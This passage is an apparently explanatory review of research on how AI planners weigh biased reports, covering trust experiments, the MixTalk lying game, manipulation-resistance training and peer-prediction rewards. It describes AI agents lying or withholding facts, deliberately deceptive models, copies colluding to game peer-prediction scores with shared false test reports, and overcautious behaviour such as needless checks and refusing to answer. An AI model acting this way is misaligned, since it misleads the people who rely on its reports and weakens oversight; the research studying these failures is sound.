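Their simplest experiment compares advice with information that nobody meant to give. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more blue ones there are. The second player gets harder pictures with the same answers and makes a guess. This player then either receives the first player's advice, which needn't be honest, or secretly sees the first player's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing both roles, adjusted their guesses less towards advice than towards answers they had secretly seen. They also adjusted less when the players were competing for the reward than when they shared it. People do the same, though the models reacted more strongly to competition than people do.

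When the models reasoned in writing first, they moved further towards the other player in every condition. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way, compared with 34% to 37% for people. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the first player had the easier picture.

The next experiment used the recommendations for a credit card, a medicine or a house that Oktar and colleagues had shown to people. The language model rated the offer for 16 combinations of recommender and reward. In separate conversations, it rated how much each recommender cared about the listener and how much each reward would matter to the recommender. Wu and colleagues put those two ratings into the rational model of a vigilant listener and correlated its predictions with the language model's ratings of the offer.

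GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.91, and three other large models without built-in reasoning reached 0.79 to 0.88. The reasoning models did worse, at about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and an average of 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the model itself received the recommendation, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one. Helping a user is closer to what a planner does when it reads reports on a firm's behalf.

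These staged cases make the motive obvious, since the model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation and only the recommender and the reward changed. For a more realistic test, the researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and replaced the brand names with general descriptions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated each product, how much the channel gained from the deal and how much the channel cared about its viewers. No correlation exceeded 0.19, and some were about zero.

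Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. The highest correlation was 0.31, far below those in the staged cases. Even with this sentence, the models mostly did worse on the longest quarter of the transcripts than on the shortest.

### What these correlations can show

A high correlation means that a model's judgments are consistent with each other. If the model rates a stranger as selfish and the bonus as valuable, it also rates the stranger's recommendation lower. The correlation doesn't show that the model discounts by the right amount. Suppose three managers inflate their forecasts by 10, 20 and 30 units, and a planner subtracts 1, 2 and 3. The corrections correlate perfectly with the inflation, but the planner still makes 9, 18 and 27 units too many.

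The comparison also uses the model's own ratings of trust and incentives without checking their accuracy, so a model that greatly overestimated how much salespeople cared about their customers, and believed them accordingly, could score well.

Low correlations are ambiguous too. A sensible viewer might use a sponsored segment's description of the product, which the rational model ignores. Every channel had a sponsor, so the incentives may have varied less than between a $0 bonus and a $1,000 one, which alone would lower the correlation. Nobody measured how good the products were, so the experiment can't show whether the adverts misled the models.

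### When the reader can check a few claims

Planners often receive reports that mix claims they can check with claims they can't. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game called MixTalk to study this problem in *Verification Required*. One AI agent, the sender, knows 12 or 24 facts about a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim, each scored from 0 to 4. It chooses which facts to state and whether to state them truthfully, then adds a short supporting statement. It gains if the receiver, another AI agent, overrates some facts and rates others correctly.

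The receiver has tools for checking half the facts but may use them only two to eight times, depending on the version. Some checks are unreliable. The receiver then estimates every fact, and its payoff is its accuracy minus a deduction for each check. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its reward.

Five models played one another as both sender and receiver. The table averages results from the games with 12 and 24 facts. The last column is the share of all facts, weighted by importance, that the sender stated truthfully but the receiver didn't believe.

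| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks | Payoff as receiver | Regret as receiver | True claims disbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 13% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 6% |
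| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 12% |

Good senders were mostly poor receivers. Kimi was among the best senders and the second-worst receiver, while Gemini was the worst sender and nearly the best receiver. But Grok did reasonably well in both roles and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both, so the pattern is weak evidence about models in general. It still suggests that a firm shouldn't choose a planner for its skill at arguing a case.

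The receivers hardly differed in accuracy, and their payoffs differed mostly because of how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1 mini checked so much that it would have had a higher payoff if it had done nothing.

*Regret* here is the gap between a receiver's payoff and that of the best of the five receivers in the same game. It is averaged over games against whichever sender produced the largest gap. GPT-5 mini's regret of 0.19 is about a third of its average payoff. Some of this regret is due to luck, because the comparison picks the best receiver after each game. The measure also can't detect a mistake that all five models make.

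An overall score can hide over-scepticism. GPT-5 mini disbelieved more true claims than any other model, yet it had the highest payoff because it spent little on checks.

To see how checking affects behaviour, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. Without checks, Grok lied much more, and GPT-5 mini became less accurate and more suspicious. When GPT-5 mini could see the truth about every fact that Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped lying and instead left out unfavourable facts. This is only one pair of models, but the theories of cheap talk and of evidence that informants can withhold predict both changes.

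The researchers also tried to improve Grok's play as a receiver without retraining it. They took the games in which the best receiver had done well against a successful sender, and calculated how often the receiver checked each kind of claim and how many checks it used. They put these figures into Grok's prompt, with a cap on checks 25% above the average. Grok's regret fell by 24% and its payoff rose by 6.5% in the games with 24 facts. In the games with 12 facts, regret fell by 5% and payoff rose by 0.8%.

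The prompt helped mainly because it led Grok to spend less on checks without losing accuracy. There is little sign that it improved how Grok read claims. The senders' messages were the same as before, so no sender had a chance to exploit Grok's new habits.

### Have newer models improved?

Some newer coordinating models still rely heavily on who an informant appears to be. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested eight of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each had four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal. The researchers changed the sub-agents' labels but not the models behind them. Swapping the labels for the coordinator's own model family with those for other families made the coordinator obtain the risky response nearly three times as often.

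The coordinator acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent contradicted it. When the coordinator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Of the remedies that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. A planner needs each informant's track record to judge reliability, and a firm can provide that record without the brand name.

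Trust in a speaker can also mislead models that only observe. In Werewolf, a party game where some players, the wolves, secretly work against the rest, *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) found that models tended to accept accusations, especially from players they trusted, even when the accuser was a wolf.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how advice affects an agent's actions. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, attempted 24 tasks. Each task was to find a safe download among risky websites, choose the best of four online listings or choose the code change that fixed a fault. Another model, which knew the right answer, sent advice meant either to help or to mislead, and the agent didn't know which.

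The researchers then tried two remedies. One was a sentence in the prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative. In the other, the model first chose an action without seeing the advice and separately rated the advised action, and software decided between the two actions. The average success rates were approximately as follows.

| | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice at all | 71% | 71% |
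| Advice without a remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Separate rating and software | 67% | 74% |

The models could often recognise bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated misleading advice at −0.47 on average and helpful advice at 0.54. But they apparently didn't use this judgment enough when choosing what to do.

With the separate rating, agents did about as well as if they had no adviser. The software follows the advised action only if its estimate of the adviser's usefulness is higher than the model's own success rate. This estimate starts at 0.5, and one piece of advice with a positive rating $v$ raises it to

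$$0.5+0.25\,v^2$$

A model that succeeds 70% of the time unaided will therefore follow a first piece of advice it disagrees with only if it rates the advice above 0.89. This protects the model from most bad advice but also wastes most good advice. On these averages, ignoring advisers works best if fewer than about 61% of them are helpful, and believing them works best if more than about 68% are. The procedure works best only between those limits, which are rough because there were just 24 tasks. A lower threshold would suit an agent that is worse at the task than its adviser, as a planner usually is when a manager has private information.

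### A test with exact answers

The models did much better in a test where they knew the odds. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios where they worked with partners who sometimes fail. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner, check the work or provide help. The prompt gives the rules, probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the lowest-cost action at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol chose that action all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3% and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%.

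Many of the errors were unnecessary checks. In one scenario, a check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later cost by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. Sonnet bought a check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it should have started without one. The models bought 108 unnecessary checks in these scenarios, 61 of which would have been worthless even if free.

Chu and Huang also built 36 pairs of histories that differ only in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence arose. Sonnet changed its choice in exactly the pairs where it should have. But it made the best choice in both histories in only 86% of the pairs, because it sometimes reacted too strongly. For instance, after a partner's success it paid for a contract with performance incentives when the basic one was enough, and after a failure it paid for a full guarantee when the incentives were enough.

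Most of these partners are unreliable rather than self-interested. GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that a current model can judge well how much to rely on a partner when it knows the odds, but a planner usually has to work out the odds from facts such as how a manager's bonus works.

### What the existing tests leave out

None of these tests covers everything a test of discounting should. Such a test should show how a planner's decision changes when only the informant's motive changes. It should also show whether the planner can find the motive in ordinary paperwork, treats honest informants fairly and copes with informants who learn.

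| Test | Same report, different motive | Motive buried in a long file | Honest informants | Decisions compared with an exact optimum | Informants adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, recommendations | size of reward varies, not its direction | no | some have no reward | no, ratings only | no |
| Wu and colleagues, sponsored videos | no | partly | no | no, ratings only | no |
| Mahmud and colleagues | no | no, both sides know it | some true claims | no, best of five models | no |
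| Mao and colleagues | labels vary | no | yes | no | no |
| Robinson and colleagues | no | no, nobody states it | yes | right answer known | in one task, partly |
| Chu and Huang | evidence varies, seldom the motive | no | yes | yes | no, partners follow fixed rules |

Researchers have gone further in testing AI agents that write reports. Zhou and colleagues held the evidence fixed and changed the payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues compared advisers with exact equilibria, but the AI model is always the adviser in their benchmark, so it can't show how a model would interpret the advice.

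### One test item with numbers

A test item could be a file about the northern region. Monthly demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20. The manager knows next month's demand and reports 120. As before, a surplus unit costs the firm €4 and a missing one €6. The file also summarises the company's experience with three pay schemes:

- Managers with a bonus on sales volume report 15 units too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10.
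- Managers whose forecast becomes their quota report 15 units too low on average, with the same standard deviation.
- Managers on a fixed salary report exactly what they know.

The test changes only the sentence that states which scheme applies to this manager. Under the Bayesian correction used earlier, a report of 120 from a manager with a volume bonus implies demand of 100 + 0.8 × (120 − 115), or 104. If the forecast sets a quota, the same report implies 100 + 0.8 × (120 − 85), or 128. The planner should add about two units to either estimate because shortages cost more than surpluses.

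The last two columns show the expected extra cost compared with the best order, first for a planner that always believes the report and then for one that always treats it as inflated.

| Manager's pay | Best order | Extra cost of making 120 | Extra cost of making 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on volume | 106 | €31 | €0 |
| Forecast sets quota | 130 | €23 | €98 |
| Fixed salary | 120 | €0 | €84 |

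If the test had used only the volume bonus, the planner that always cuts the forecast would have looked perfect. A planner that ignored the report and made 105, the best quantity to make without a report, would have looked almost as good. Across all three versions, the believer loses €18 on average and the sceptic loses €61.

The test should score the planner's order rather than ask how much it trusts the manager, because a model's stated trust can conflict with its choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models said they trusted human experts more than algorithms. But when the same models had to pick one after seeing both track records, they generally picked the algorithm, even though it had performed worse. The order should be scored by its expected cost rather than by one month's simulated sales, so that luck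 doesn't affect the score.

The test should include some managers who have a volume bonus but also a long record of exact forecasts. For these managers the best order is 120, and a planner that orders 106 is applying a stereotype. The test should report losses on honest and interested managers separately, so that good results on one group can't hide bad results on the other.

Each test item should have a short version, in which a sentence describing the pay scheme appears next to the forecast, and a long version, in which the same sentence appears deep in a forty-page personnel file. The sentence shouldn't call the bonus a conflict of interest, since a model may react to the label without thinking about the motive. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites evidence of this from a study of AI shopping agents, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*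 (2025). The agents penalised items labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed, although platforms have commercial interests too.

If the planner does well only on the short version, the tester can open a new conversation with a copy of the planner, give it the same file, and ask how the manager's pay works. A wrong answer suggests that the planner missed the sentence about pay, while a correct answer suggests that it found the sentence but didn't use it. The tester can also tell the planner that demand will be 104, give or take 9, and ask for an order. If the planner still orders the wrong amount, it has trouble with stock planning rather than with motives.

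A harder version of the test leaves out the company's experience with the pay schemes. No single order size is then correct, because the planner has to guess how much managers skew their forecasts. Compared with its order under the salary, the planner should still order less under the volume bonus and more when the forecast sets a quota.

If a test item's budget covers every request, exaggeration does little harm. In simulations in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026), a planner lost most by ignoring strategic reports when resources were moderately scarce. Items about dividing a budget would therefore separate good planners from bad ones most clearly if the budget covered some of the requests but not all of them.

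### Letting the informants learn

A planner that passes these items may still fail in use, because managers respond to how it treats their reports. The tester can simulate this with the earlier model, in which managers inflate more when the planner gives their reports more weight. To measure that weight, the tester gives a copy of the planner the same report raised by ten units. If the order rises by eight units, the weight is 0.8. The simulated managers then adjust their next reports to that weight.

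The tester can run the planner through several years of simulated months and compare its mean squared error with the known values for different strategies. With the earlier numbers, the error is 156 for a planner that subtracts the average inflation but otherwise gives reports full weight, 80 for one that keeps refitting its correction, and 73 for one that commits to the best fixed weight.

AI agents could play the managers instead, but they might be too easy to handle. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studied an AI agent that reports its confidence to a user and has a reputation to protect. In situations where theory predicts it will always claim high confidence on hard tasks, it did so only 72% of the time on average. It overestimated how much trust it would lose from a failed bluff. A planner that copes with such agents might still lose to a manager who judges the risk correctly, so the simulated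 managers should stay in the test.

Some models are more cautious than others, whatever their informants do. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) controls for this by comparing each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. The same comparison would show how much of a planner's discounting comes from what it learned from the managers' records.

The test should also change a manager's pay partway through. Suppose the northern manager moves from a volume bonus to a fixed salary in month 30, with the change recorded in the file. The planner should then immediately stop discounting the manager's reports. If it keeps relying on the old records, it will order 106 when the manager truthfully reports 120, which costs €84 that month. The number of months it takes to stop discounting measures its over-scepticism.

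## Training AI models to weigh and give honest reports

If a planner fails such tests, the firm can add a reminder to the prompt, train the planner, or train the models that write the reports. Training the planner is simpler in one way, because the trainer can reward decisions that turn out well. A reporting model often knows things the trainer doesn't, so the trainer needs a reward that the model can't earn by lying.

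### Learning to ignore manipulation

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained small open models to make decisions for a user while other parties try to sway them. Their collection of tasks, LoyalAgent-Bench, includes 3,598 such decisions on topics such as financial products, purchases and disputed news. Each item lists the user's requirements, three options and a shuffled set of evidence cards. Two to five cards are clean, meaning factual and relevant, and two to five are manipulated, with tricks such as fake reviews, false deadlines and paid endorsements. No label shows which are which. The right decision is the one the clean cards support on their own.

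In one item, the user wants renters insurance that costs at most $45 a month and meets three other conditions. The clean cards show that a policy meets all four conditions. The manipulated cards, which include a scare story and a fake discount, push the user to ask the insurer for more verification. The right answer is to buy, so a model that hesitates at any sign of manipulation gets it wrong.

The reward for each answer is

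$$R=-1+1.5\,D+0.5\,F$$

where $D$ is 1 for the right decision and 0 for a wrong one. $F$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the clean cards support the reasons the model gives, according to another language model. A right decision with sound reasons earns 1, a right decision with unsupported reasons earns 0.5, and a wrong decision earns at most −0.5. The model being trained answered each item eight times, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

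The table shows how often each model chose the right option when prompted to think about who might be trying to influence the decision.

| Model | No special prompt or training | With the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 52% | 54% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 83% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 87% | – |

For the smallest model, the prompt worked better than training. But two-thirds of the training examples were for a different skill, negotiating without revealing the user's secrets. When Huang and colleagues trained the same model only on resisting manipulation, it reached 86%, though they ran this version just once.

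Maths training didn't help. Qwen3 4B made the right decision 51% of the time after practising school maths and 45% after also practising harder competition problems, even though its score on a separate maths test rose from 58% to 64%. General ability may still matter at a larger scale, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did well without any of this training.

The trained models' remaining mistakes were mostly errors of judgment. In a sample of 100 answers from Marin, 22 decisions were wrong, but the clean evidence supported the reasons given for 19 of them. Marin was right 87% of the time when advising on purchases, where it could often match a product to a list of requirements, but only 69% of the time on news, politics and health, where it had to weigh evidence. A planner reading forecasts has to weigh evidence more than match requirements.

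Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with manipulation, because training may have made the models better at choosing between options in general. Testing them on the clean cards alone would show how much of the improvement this explains, but the researchers didn't do that. A single model also wrote all the manipulated cards, and every kind of trick in the test appeared in training. The trained models may have learned to recognise that model's style, which wouldn't help them with a real sales manager.

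### Rejecting a report or discounting it

The manipulated cards in LoyalAgent-Bench contain no useful information by design, so a model loses nothing by ignoring them. An inflated forecast is still informative because it rises and falls with demand. A planner that ignored the northern manager's reports and always expected 100 units would typically be wrong by 20 units. That error is slightly larger than if it believed every report, and more than twice as large as if it corrected for the inflation.

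The reward for good reasons could even discourage planners from discounting biased reports. Suppose a planner writes, "The manager has a volume bonus and reports 140, so demand is probably about 120." If the manager's forecast counts as a manipulated card, the planner earns nothing for this reason because it relies on that card, and the right decision would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed how one-sided training can go wrong. They had pairs of models argue about trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it led to more correct answers later in the argument, and they trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from cases where it should resist persuasion, another only from cases where it should accept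 it, and a third from a balanced mixture.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | Kept a right answer when challenged | Accepted a right correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| giving way only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| standing firm only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| balanced | 80% | 69% | 75% |

On a separate test that contained only misinformation, the version trained to stand firm looked best, adopting 15% of the false claims, compared with 23% for the balanced version and 61% for the untrained model. In some training runs, however, it had learned to avoid being misled by refusing to answer questions at all. The models are old, but a firm could make the same mistake by training a newer planner only on dishonest managers.

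Balanced training taught the models to compare how plausible the two answers seemed. In the 8B version, the probabilities the model gave the two answers alone predicted 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. Comparing plausibility works for trivia that the model partly remembers. It doesn't help much with next month's demand, because 100 and 140 are both plausible and only the manager knows which is closer, so the planner has to judge the manager instead.

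### Learning whom to trust

A planner can judge a manager by the manager's past reports, but rewarding it for correct answers may not teach it to do so. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models a question, two other agents' answers and a record of five earlier rounds in which one agent had always been right and the other always wrong. After training with a reward for correct answers, Qwen 2.5 3B got 86.5% of maths questions right when it could see the agents' reasoning.

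The researchers then swapped the agents, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong. Accuracy fell only to 81.1%, though a model that relied on the record should have done much worse. The model had mostly learned to judge the current answers and had ignored the record. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7%.

Splitting the task into two steps improved accuracy. The model first received only the record and was rewarded for naming the reliable agent. It then received the new question and answers, along with its own notes on the agents. Accuracy on the maths questions rose to 100%. When the model received only the agents' final answers, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 81.1%. Adding the reward without splitting the task made results worse, because the model used the current answers to guess which agent was reliable.

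A firm could train its planner in the same way. The planner would use a manager's pay terms and past forecasts to estimate how much the manager exaggerates before seeing the new forecast. But the agents in this experiment were either reliable or unreliable, so the model never had to correct a biased answer. Zhou, Song and colleagues also warn that a model may rely too much on an agent that used to be reliable. Training should therefore include managers who forecast accurately for two years and then start to exaggerate when a launch depends on their forecast.

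### Training on forecasts that are biased but useful

None of these experiments trained a model on reports that are both biased and informative. A firm could do this with simulated managers, because the trainer would know the true demand figures. The same forecast should appear with each of the three pay schemes, as in the test item about the northern region, so that the planner can earn a high reward only by taking the scheme into account.

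A planner may expect the same mixture of honest and dishonest managers in its work as it met in training. If most managers in training were dishonest, it may be too sceptical in a firm where most are honest. The trainer can vary the share of honest managers from one simulated firm to the next, so that the planner has to estimate that share from the records.

The planner's reward can be the negative of its order's cost, at the usual €4 for each surplus unit and €6 for each missing one. Suppose a manager with a volume bonus reports 140 and demand turns out to be 118. An order of 140 would cost €88 and an order of 100 would cost €108, but an order of 122 would cost only €16, so the planner does better here by using the report but discounting it.

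Actual demand is a noisy guide, though. After this manager reports 140, ordering 130 costs about €11 more on average than ordering 122, but it is cheaper in more than a quarter of months. In a simulation, the trainer can remove this noise by scoring each order on its expected cost. With real records, the trainer has to use actual sales from many months.

If honest managers appear in training, this reward already penalises excessive scepticism, because a planner that cuts honest forecasts runs short of stock. If honest managers are rare, the trainer can give their cases more weight, but too much weight would make the planner gullible.

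Training should also penalize unnecessary checks. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the six models that bought a needless check in the scenario from Chu and Huang described earlier, but it made the best choice at every later step. A reward based only on the final decision would not have penalized the needless check, but a reward based on total cost would have. Telling models the exact odds corrected some of their errors but caused new ones, so training should reward good actions as well as accurate beliefs.

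### Managers who learn during training

Simulated managers also need to respond to the planner. Suppose the firm trains the planner on records from a time when it took every forecast at face value. With the earlier numbers, managers in those records exaggerated by about 19 units on average. Once the trained planner starts discounting their forecasts, they exaggerate by only about 13, and the planner makes about 4 units too few each month.

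If the trainer scores each month separately, the planner learns to give the forecasts a weight of 0.8. The better weight of 0.71 raises rewards only in later months, so the planner learns it only if the trainer scores a whole simulated run of months. Each copy of the planner in training also needs its own managers. If all the copies share the same managers, a copy that lowers its weight takes the full drop in reward but gets only a small part of the later gain.

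Another option is self-play, in which one AI model learns to write the reports while another learns to read them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides of a cheap-talk game were learning agents. The sender's messages tended to carry less information as its bias grew, as the theory predicts. But *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that when the two sides' interests differ, this kind of learning never produces a stable language. The proof concerns simple learning programs rather than language models. Still, a planner trained this way may end up fitted to whatever its partner was doing when training stopped. Also training it against earlier versions of the partner and managers that follow fixed rules would make it less dependent on one opponent.

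MixTalk, a game built by Mahmud and colleagues, could be used to train models because it combines true and false claims with costly checks. So far they have used it only with models that were already trained. The sender always has a reason to mislead and the receiver knows it, so a trainer would have to add honest senders and hide some senders' motives from the receiver.

### Rewarding reporters when the answer is known

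Training an agent to be loyal to its user can make it a less useful informant for the planner. Huang and colleagues also taught their models to protect facts that the other side could exploit, such as a buyer's budget limit. For Llama, the share of such information that an opponent could recover from a reply fell from 37% to 6%. The models didn't seem to do this by lying, since false or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, about as often as before training. If Division A used such an agent in a budget round, the planner could expect few outright lies but might never learn that the division could run the project on half the money.

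A sub-agent that reports on its own work needs different training. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the agent never loses by guessing, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out. The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If saying "I don't know" earns zero, an agent that is right with probability $p$ should answer only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

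With a penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Models trained on logic puzzles with higher penalties made fewer errors. Merely telling leading models about the penalty had little effect. They rarely declined to answer even when the penalty was 100 points, though they should then have answered only when about 99% sure.

The firm could use this rule to train sub-agents that review files. A claim to have read every file would count as an answer, and the firm could check it against a log of opened files. In some training tasks, the planner should choose between agents based on their reports, so that the agents also learn to be honest when they are competing to be chosen.

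### Peer prediction as a training reward

When nobody knows the right answer, the trainer can compare the models' answers with one another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turned peer prediction into a training reward. Several models answer the same question, and a separate, usually much smaller model acts as the scorer. The scorer estimates how likely another model's answer $A_t$ is, first without seeing answer $A_s$ and then after seeing it. The score for $A_s$ is

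$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

An answer earns points if it helps the scorer predict the other answers. For example, it earns 1.39 points if it raises the scorer's probability for another answer from 10% to 40%, and loses 0.69 points if it lowers that probability from 10% to 5%.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then recovered most of the lost accuracy by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. These answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. The scorer had 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained, and had no access to the correct answers. Training on these pairs also worked better than asking a 7B model to judge the answers directly.

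A weak scorer can be an advantage in peer prediction, which generally resisted deception better as the size gap between the scorer and the models it scored grew. It still worked when the models were more than 100 times the scorer's size. By contrast, when a model directly judged the answers of deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, its verdicts were worse than random guesses. Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror. A weak juror depends on witnesses more than a capable juror, who can work out much of the case alone, so honest testimony helps the weak juror more and false testimony does more damage.

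The pattern has exceptions. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Mistral 7B answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher 53% of the time with a 7B scorer and 72% of the time with a 0.36B scorer. But with a 3B scorer, the honest copy of Qwen 2.5 7B scored higher only 44% of the time. How well the method works also depends on the subject. Scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across areas of mathematics, but the correlation was almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A manager's knowledge of local customers is probably more like general knowledge than mathematics.

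### What happens if the models coordinate?

The paper's theorems show that a model can't gain by deceiving alone, but they don't cover models that deceive together. Suppose a program fails its tests, and four sub-agents report whether it passed. Before seeing any report, the scorer assigns equal probability to "passed" and "failed". After seeing one report, it assigns an 80% chance that another will agree. Each agreement then earns 0.47 and each disagreement loses 0.92. If one agent lies, it averages −0.92 against the other three, while the honest agents average 0.01. If three agents tell the same lie, they average 0.01 and the honest agent averages −0.92.

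Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7B scorer, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but deceivers scored better once they made up half the group. With a 0.36B scorer, even in groups with three deceivers, a copy generally scored higher by answering honestly than by deceiving if the other copies' answers stayed the same. Comparing the honest copy's score with the deceivers' scores in those groups gave mixed results.

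This experiment varied the number of deceivers but not how closely they coordinated. In the example with the failed tests, a smaller scorer wouldn't necessarily help, because identical false reports predict one another as well as identical true reports do.

Training could also cause unplanned coordination. The theorem compares an honest model with one that changes its answers while the others stay the same. If all the participants are copies of the model in training, each update changes them all, and they may drift towards the same false claim. The repair of Llama doesn't test this risk, because the researchers collected all the answers before training began. A trainer who repeats the process with new answers should check accuracy after each round.

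Mixing in some questions whose answers the trainer knows would make a shared lie less attractive. In the example, an honest agent among three liars gains 1.39 points by joining them. If the trainer knows the answers to 5% of the questions, a lie on one of those has to lower the agent's score by about 28 points to cancel that gain. The agents must also be unable to tell which questions those are.
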